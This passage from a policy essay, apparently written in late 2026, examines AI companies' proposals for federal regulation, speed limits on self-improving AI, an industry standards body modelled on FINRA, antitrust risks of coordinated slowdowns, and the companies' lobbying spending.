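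He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. They can learn much more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. He also says a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this work without losing commercial advantage. This is the same argument as the enforcer's in the race between two laboratories, and a company that was ahead would have an additional reason to make it.

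### Speed limits on self-improving AI

On 30 November, Amodei went further again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News describes them in detail in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government testers, or private ones approved by the government, would examine the models with access like an employee's. Officials could stop a model's training, internal use or release, including when it reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

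The remaining principle is a speed limit. A developer that trains a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its successors without people taking part, and to give researchers time to study each model before it helps to build another.

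The limit would matter more as AI did more of the research. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each model and can't start the next one until the last is finished and available. A 60-day wait would lengthen each generation by half, from 120 days to 180. If AI cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would triple the length of a generation, from 30 days to 90. Actual delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

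Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the proposed wait on itself, which may grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During those 14 days it will still use models it considers safe for work on security and safety. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. The delay could have displeased new investors, since the company had listed its shares only on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These steps are better evidence of sincerity than an essay. They also restrict Anthropic less than the law it wants would, since 14 days is at most a quarter of the proposed wait and smaller research projects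 continued through the delay.

Amodei also wants to keep state regulation and lawsuits, two sources of pressure on AI companies that an industry looking for protection would normally try to remove. He writes that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care. Philip Morris, by contrast, had hoped that federal regulation would give it some shelter from the courts.

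In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with Amodei on both points but doubts that the other principles would have much force, because a company can write a risk report that meets a law's wording and reveals little. He says Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that every country joined. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

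### OpenAI's turn to binding rules

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which was mostly about new taxes and a larger safety net to help society adjust to AI more capable than people. LeoDex's *Sam Altman pitches post-development AI regulation to Capitol Hill* reported that Altman met members of Congress and White House officials on 3 June and proposed making risk evaluations mandatory without requiring approval before release. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, to run the evaluations. Altman's request was weaker than the one he made in 2023 and the one Amodei made in June 2026.

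OpenAI also wanted the United States to set standards for other countries through the international forum that Altman had proposed. Lehane argued in July that a single American standard would speed up exports of AI built on democratic values. A national testing regime would therefore help OpenAI's sales as well as safety, and he presented this as an advantage.

On 9 September, after the Hugging Face break-in came to light on 21 July, OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned in December. He wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory reports of serious incidents. He argued that voluntary commitments were not enough because AI was already speeding up parts of AI research. AFP, in NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful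 AI Models*, called the request a reversal for OpenAI, which had resisted regulation. The proposals closely resembled rules that the European Union had just agreed to loosen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

Lehane endorsed four Californian bills on the same day, some of which OpenAI had previously lobbied against. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) found in official records that Newsom signed two of them that day. SB 813 sets up a way to approve independent organisations that assess AI risks, but does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Supporting these two bills therefore committed OpenAI to little in the short term. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and checks on orders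 for synthetic DNA.

OpenAI says the rules it proposes would not protect it from competitors. Lehane wants them to bind only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and to exempt start-ups and researchers. He also opposes using safety law to restrict open-weight models, most of which, he says, compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. These would be odd requests from a company trying to exclude smaller rivals. Critics close to the White House still suspect the companies of seeking rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. Infobae's *Algo más que compromisos voluntarios* (2026) interpreted the request as a way to cover small companies with dangerous technology, because it ties duties to what a model can do rather than to a company's size. Until Congress defines "capability", the rules could be read as either exempting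 small companies or covering them.

Within a week, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down even without a law from Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). In November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Lehane published an agenda for the 2028 presidential election that included ways to restrict or shut down dangerous AI systems. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned OpenAI's commitment to stronger safety standards, given its record of opposing some of them.

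On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and society could raise that limit as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate at each level of capability before going further. For the first level, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

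They prefer to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI decided to publish its own perplexity scores over time even though competitors could learn from them. The proposal doesn't specify who would set or enforce the limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal.

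OpenAI's stated reason is that a company that is careful alone falls behind its rivals. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other laboratories held themselves to similar standards. If that is the problem, published scores would help somewhat. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that companies can restrain themselves more easily when they can't hide new capabilities from each other. But a company could publish good scores and still train in secret, so OpenAI would need inspectors to check whether its rivals had slowed too, or would have to trust them.

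### Who would be bound, and who would decide

Meta and Nvidia have been less eager for binding rules. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law it was meant to explain. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in December 2025 that separate state rules would bring the AI industry to a halt and that he wanted a single federal standard. He has also campaigned against the limits on chip exports that Amodei wants to tighten. Nvidia sells chips to all the developers, so it gains little from rules that favour one of them and would lose sales if they all slowed down.

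| Company and date | Request | Who would be bound | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Licences to develop powerful AI | Developers above a set level of capability | A new federal agency |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tests for four dangers, with power to block release | Developers of models above a compute threshold | The federal government, advised by outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Review up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | Makers of any frontier model sold in the US, open or closed | An industry-funded body with federal oversight |
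| Microsoft and xAI, July 2026 | Welcomed Google DeepMind's plan, xAI as a starting point | As in that plan | As in that plan |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Common tests, independent assessment and incident reports | A handful of well-resourced laboratories | Congress, with federal testers |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Power to stop training too, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before AI improves its successor | Companies at or near the frontier | Federal authorities, with states free to go further |
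| Meta, September 2026 | The voluntary accord with the White House | Companies that signed | Each company |
| Nvidia, December 2025 | One federal standard in place of state rules | AI companies in general | Congress |

Nobody on this list has asked governments to limit the number of AI companies or control prices, the powers that made the Civil Aeronautics Board so useful to the airlines. A rule's details could still protect the leading companies. This could happen with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. OpenAI's lobbyists support some of its provisions, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the commentator amuseonx.

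Under the bill, large developers would publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. Very large ones would also have to hire an organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan is good enough. To count as very large, a company would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. The heaviest duties would therefore fall on the leading companies. They would pay more than their smaller rivals, so the bill would be a poor way to drive those rivals out.

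The commentator is more worried about the supply of assessors. If only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the shortage could keep a model off the market much as a ban would. A leading company with several models on sale could wait more easily than a company with a first product and a fixed amount of cash. The bill's sponsors saw this risk and would have Congress's auditors examine the assessor market every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory review by the government itself. That would avoid dependence on a few private firms, but companies could face the same delays at a government office.

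## Is joint self-regulation by AI companies a safety measure or a cartel?

Most of the rules AI developers have asked for need an act of Congress. Developers can write others themselves, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning to do so since the summer of 2026. Joint rules could help the companies slow a race that none of them can end alone. The rules could also let them improve their products more slowly while charging customers the same price. American antitrust law forbids most agreements of that kind, whatever reason the companies give.

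### The body Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a federally overseen body to test the most capable models before release. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the independent experts would hold a majority, but Hassabis doesn't promise one in his essay.

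The body would define a frontier model by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Only models that scored high enough would be subject to the pre-release review, which would be voluntary at first and compulsory later.

Exempting weaker models could leave a gap in safety. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks as AI improves. If the threshold rises with the frontier, a company behind the frontier could release without review next year a model as dangerous as one the body examines this year. If the threshold stays where it is, each year more companies, including smaller ones, will have to submit their models.

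The leading laboratories would help write the first tests. Later the body would develop secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories if the danger became serious enough. He doesn't explain who would order the slowdown, how long it could last or what would happen to a company that refused. TechCentral points out that he also leaves open how an American body could make Chinese developers submit their models.

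### What brokers did with the same model

Hassabis's model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. It grew out of the Maloney Act of 1938, which let brokers form associations to regulate themselves, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Brokers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. Members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so staying out was expensive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every broker who deals with the public. The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

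The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that these safeguards may not be enough, because public members can also have conflicts of interest, which can change the board's priorities over time.

FINRA can fine brokers, suspend them or expel them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty until then. But FINRA is better at recording misconduct than at ending it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's public records to show that about 7% of American financial advisers had a history of misconduct. Those advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

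Brokers' self-regulation has also protected price-fixing. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed minimum commissions from 1792 until the SEC ended the practice in 1975. That year the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Federal oversight can therefore shield a cartel from antitrust law, even though regulators can also restrain it.

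The NASD missed a subtler case among its own members. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more, when it could have been an eighth. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap instead of $125. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its dealers, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by customers.

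The evidence on small brokers is harder to interpret. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023, while the number of people registered to sell securities fell much less, so the average firm grew by roughly 40%. The fixed cost of complying with the rules probably contributed, but so did the financial crisis, falling commissions and a shift of brokers into investment advice, which FINRA doesn't regulate. Small firms also lost influence. Before the 2007 merger, each firm had one vote in every board election. Afterwards, small firms elected three governors and large firms elected another three, although about nine in ten members were small.

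A private regulator also needs the backing of a public one to have real power. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI standards body that wanted to keep a model off the market would face the same problem.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be working before the end of 2026. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The administration told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The companies then carried on without federal oversight.

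Their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would do less than the body in Hassabis's essay. It would set standards for incident reports and auditors, support the outside organisations that test models, and define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice. Members of the working group disagree about whether it should also test models itself. Some think CAISI, the government's testing office, lacks the resources to test them thoroughly. No report describes SAFA as having the power to slow development, and Stan writes that its founders have not explained how it would enforce its standards.

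The shortlist for its leadership shows how few people have the right expertise and no ties to the companies. The working group reportedly considered Beth Barnes as a scientific adviser. She runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the companies' models, so she would be advising the body that decides who qualifies as an evaluator. Paul Christiano, another possible adviser, already advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

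SAFA had not launched by early December 2026, but its founders' target runs into early 2027. Meta is not a founder. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### The White House accord

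Zuckerberg signed the accord of 29 September with President Trump. Under it, each company runs its own controls, and an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check them. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the controls should watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

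On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set the deadlines for hiring auditors and convening board committees. They also agreed to form the internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without completing an audit.

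| | Federal supervisor | Who takes part | Penalty for breaking the rules | Power over the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not applicable |
| Hassabis's plan | Yes | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Later, exclusion from the US market | Could coordinate a slowdown |
| SAFA, as reported | None | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not settled | None reported |
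| White House accord | None, though a task force meets the companies | Six signatories | None | None |

On 4 December, executives from several of these companies helped King Charles III launch the Dumfries House Principles, which hold developers and users of AI jointly responsible for foreseeable harms. The National reported that these principles are also not meant to shape regulation.

### What antitrust law forbids

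Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn price-fixing among competitors, but they usually judge other agreements by their effects on competition. They could treat a promise to improve products more slowly either way.

A safety motive is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument without asking whether it was true. It held that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable, and that only Congress could make an exception.

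A closer parallel is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting it. Delay hurt the public in that case, whereas supporters of an AI slowdown expect it to help. But in both cases competitors would have agreed on how quickly to introduce a technology.

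Companies may jointly ask the government for a slowdown, because courts protect joint lobbying. They may also write standards together, within limits. In the 1980s manufacturers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with 230 new members and kept plastic conduit out of its code by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the manufacturers. A 2004 law reduces antitrust penalties for standards bodies that notify the government, follow open procedures and balance the interests of those affected. SAFA's reported tasks could probably meet those conditions if the founders admit outsiders, but an agreement among the same three companies to slow down probably could not.

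### The waiver and the lawsuit

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help developers coordinate and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

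Four subscribers sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and seeks an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no leaked documents. They treat the essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that everyone knew the legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

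The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that people who allege a conspiracy must offer facts that suggest one, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough alone. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that the joint work OpenAI confirmed was on a standards body, which is not a promise to slow down. But in the same week Altman said the industry should coordinate so that it has "enough time to do this safely", which makes the standards work harder to separate from such a promise.

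Even a weak case could deter companies because the damages could be large. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreement made the service worth 10% less for a year. The subscribers' loss would be $240 million, and triple damages would be $720 million. No ruling had been reported by early December.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced an exemption on 23 July, about seven weeks before Amodei's essay. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention a slowdown. One concern is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model.

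The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks and, separately, agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control or improves itself in ways that make these things likely.

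Companies that agreed on a delay would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, describing the danger and the restriction. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The notices would be secret. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that would probably increase the risks from AI overall.

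Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts. But the bill applies that prohibition only to information sharing. Two developers might claim protection for an agreement in which one limited its model's use in hospitals and the other limited its model's use in banking. They would have to prove a safety purpose, but the ban on dividing markets wouldn't apply.

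An earlier House version was stricter. Representative Robert Latta's proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also required notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. It allowed companies to exchange information to coordinate a delay, but did not expressly protect agreements. Companies would also have lost their protection if either agency decided they were unreasonably harming competition.

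The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). When the subscribers sued, they could still point out that Congress had enacted neither measure.

According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, which could look like "moat digging". He is also a vice chair of the task force that settled the accord's deadlines with the six companies. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

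Guidance may come too late to be useful. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that the agencies often take months to give formal advice. In its view, fear of antitrust law has already held back a joint response to distillation, which threatens all the leading developers.

### Could the leaders slow down alone?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, argues that the leading companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down, because each of them can do it alone. He is right about the law, which doesn't oblige a company to improve its product at any particular speed. Recent events also support him, since OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns, and Anthropic later postponed its next training run.

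One company's pause has limited effect, however. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of the next company, and the top three are eight months ahead of everyone else. If the leader paused alone, it could delay a new capability by at most two months, because the second company would then reach it. All three pausing together could delay it by eight months. Similarly, in Gan's model of the race, one laboratory's restraint reduces the danger only about a quarter as much as a common rule does.

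Sacks's objection still narrows the case for an exemption. A company with a lead can slow down until its rivals catch up without anyone's permission, and if it hasn't done so, its claim that competition prevents it from slowing down is less convincing. An agreement among several developers has the same limit. If Meta or a Chinese developer stayed outside, the members could delay a new capability only for as long as they were ahead of that developer. Followers also learn from leaders, so a pause by the leaders would probably slow the followers a little too.

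### Who gets to write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but sees the dispute as being about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

He has good reason to worry about participation. SAFA's working group comes from three companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, also includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but no start-ups or smaller companies, according to Just Security. Customers have no seat in the SAFA plan either, though any loss of competition would hurt them. The old New York Stock Exchange and the NASD show that members of a self-regulator may protect prices that profit them, and that an official supervisor may take decades to stop them.

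The word "cartel" fits some parts of the plans better than others. A common format for incident reports doesn't make AI models scarcer or more expensive. A joint slowdown might do both, or it might save the members money by letting them postpone the next training run. The best reply to Gomez is Hassabis's exemption for developers behind the frontier, which would leave companies like Cohere free to undercut the leaders. But SAFA has no published rules that guarantee such an exemption, and customers may expect certification even from an exempt company.

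His complaint about who writes the rules is therefore still valid, though wider membership and independent funding would address much of it. The Council on Foreign Relations would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what counts as safe. It compares company funding of that work to the way issuers paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

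### Evaluators without penalties

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, objects that outside evaluators can't hold a company to its promises without the power to impose penalties. The accord is open to this objection because each company hires its own auditor, and a bad report leads at most to a discussion among the company's directors.

Some evaluators have better terms than the accord requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had the employee-like access that Amodei had promised the month before. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact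 confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's work shows both the value of this access and its limits. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. No outsider could have learned this from Anthropic's published models alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions meant readers had to trust METR's judgement of evidence they couldn't see.

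Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on the point Karpf raises, because supervisors work for a regulator that can restrict a bank's business. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Publicity does have some effect. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, although it gave expectations about future models as the reason. Published findings may also help California enforce SB 53, which lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. An evaluator inside the company is well placed to notice such a violation.

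Karpf's objection therefore still applies to the accord and to SAFA as reported. Congress could answer it by giving a regulator the power to act on evaluators' findings, though it would still matter who pays the evaluators. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that under a bill Anthropic drafted for Congress, developers might pay the evaluators' salaries. The government could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only a federal court in Washington could issue the order. Those limits would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns like the one in June, but many bad evaluation results would have no consequences.

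### Is the exemption a ruse?

Hanley and Rao, two critics of the proposed waiver, call it a ruse. Much of what the companies say they want to do is already legal. They can share safety research, test each other's models and write standards, as long as they don't use the meetings to limit competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked together for weeks before anyone granted them a waiver. On this view, a waiver would mainly protect conduct that antitrust law rightly forbids.

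The companies' best reply is that a joint slowdown might be necessary, and that existing law would probably forbid it even if everyone involved were sincere. The engineers' case suggests that a court would not weigh the safety benefits against the loss of competition, and the subscribers' suit shows that the legal risk is real. Support for the Banks–Schiff bill extends beyond the companies that would benefit. Google endorsed it, as did two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. Schiff doesn't think an exemption is a substitute for regulation. In October, MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quoted him as saying that the industry faces "too much of a collective action problem".

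Hanley and Rao's charge of bad faith is therefore hard to sustain against everyone who supports an exemption, but their warning applies to the Senate's text, which would let competitors restrict their output after a secret notice, without approval or a time limit. An existing American law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, is stricter. It gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements for national defence, but a government official must sponsor the agreement, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Officials monitor the meetings, and the agreement expires unless the government renews it.

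Congress could also order the slowdown itself. Companies that obey a legal limit aren't making an agreement with each other, so they wouldn't need a waiver, and the limit would also bind Meta and any other developer that refused to join. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November would work this way. A company that wanted an exemption but opposed such a law would be much harder to defend against the charge of forming a cartel.

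## Does the lobbying record show companies seeking rules or fighting them?

American law requires companies to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, and political committees to disclose what they spend on federal elections. In 2026, those records show AI developers and their executives funding both sides of the argument over regulation.

### Proving capture

Every part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, from the public interest to the industry's intent, is hard to prove for AI. People disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024). Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

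Companies may also want something that is good for the public. One national set of rules would save money for small developers as well as the largest ones. A law can match a company's wishes by coincidence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has made this point about public comments on proposed rules, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).

Most writers on AI use "capture" for the case Stigler described, in which incumbents support strict rules to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues use a wider definition that includes lobbying to weaken or prevent rules. On their definition, an industry that defeats a good safety bill has captured policy just as much as one that wins licensing rules that shut out start-ups.

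### Signs of motive

Companies can hide their intent more easily than any other part of the standard, but some behaviour is easier to explain by one motive than by another. A company that only wants protection has little reason to accept a burden before its rivals do, because rules protect a company by burdening its rivals. Anthropic's delayed training run and OpenAI's cancelled release are therefore evidence of sincerity, though not conclusive, since a company may also accept a burden to impress customers or persuade legislators.

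It also matters whom the proposed rule would burden. By Hviid and Olczak's reasoning, even a rule that exempts small companies could benefit its sponsor if it drove a large rival out of the market. So it helps to check whether the rule would force out any competitor, large or small.

Another test is whether a company takes the same position in private as in public. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies publicly supporting AI regulation are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations, which lobby for their members, generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. This test is the most revealing but also the hardest to apply, because outsiders rarely learn what companies say in private meetings.

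### What the companies spend in Washington

Anthropic and OpenAI hardly lobbied the federal government a few years ago, but both have broken their own lobbying records in every quarter of 2026 so far.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |

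The figures for the first two quarters add up to the half-year totals of $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and are consistent with the quarterly figures in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Quartz (2026). Anthropic appears to have spent about $3.1 million in all of 2025, so it spent about 80% more than that in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI had never spent $1 million in a quarter before 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, so its total for 2025 was less than $4 million.

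Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's different accounting method. That method makes Nvidia's figure not strictly comparable with the others, but it doesn't explain why the same three figures would have a different sum. POGO may also have counted payments that outside lobbying firms reported. By its count, the three companies spent 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

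These sums are still small compared with what the older technology companies spend. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta and Nvidia have asked for fewer binding rules than Anthropic and OpenAI, and they spent more than twice as much. But Meta also lobbies on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*), and its filings don't give a separate figure for AI.

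Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Fortune (2026) reported that those three companies plus Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

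The filings list topics as well as sums. In the third quarter OpenAI lobbied on copyright, security tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic listed child safety, export controls and a bill to make data centres, rather than households, pay for the centres' electricity. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) explains that a listed topic doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a given provision, and a declared sum doesn't show whether it got what it wanted.

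Not all of the lobbying is about safety rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the companies lobby as much for government support of the industry as against regulation. A developer that wants cheap electricity, government contracts and permission to export would employ lobbyists even if nobody had proposed a safety law.

### Two networks and one primary

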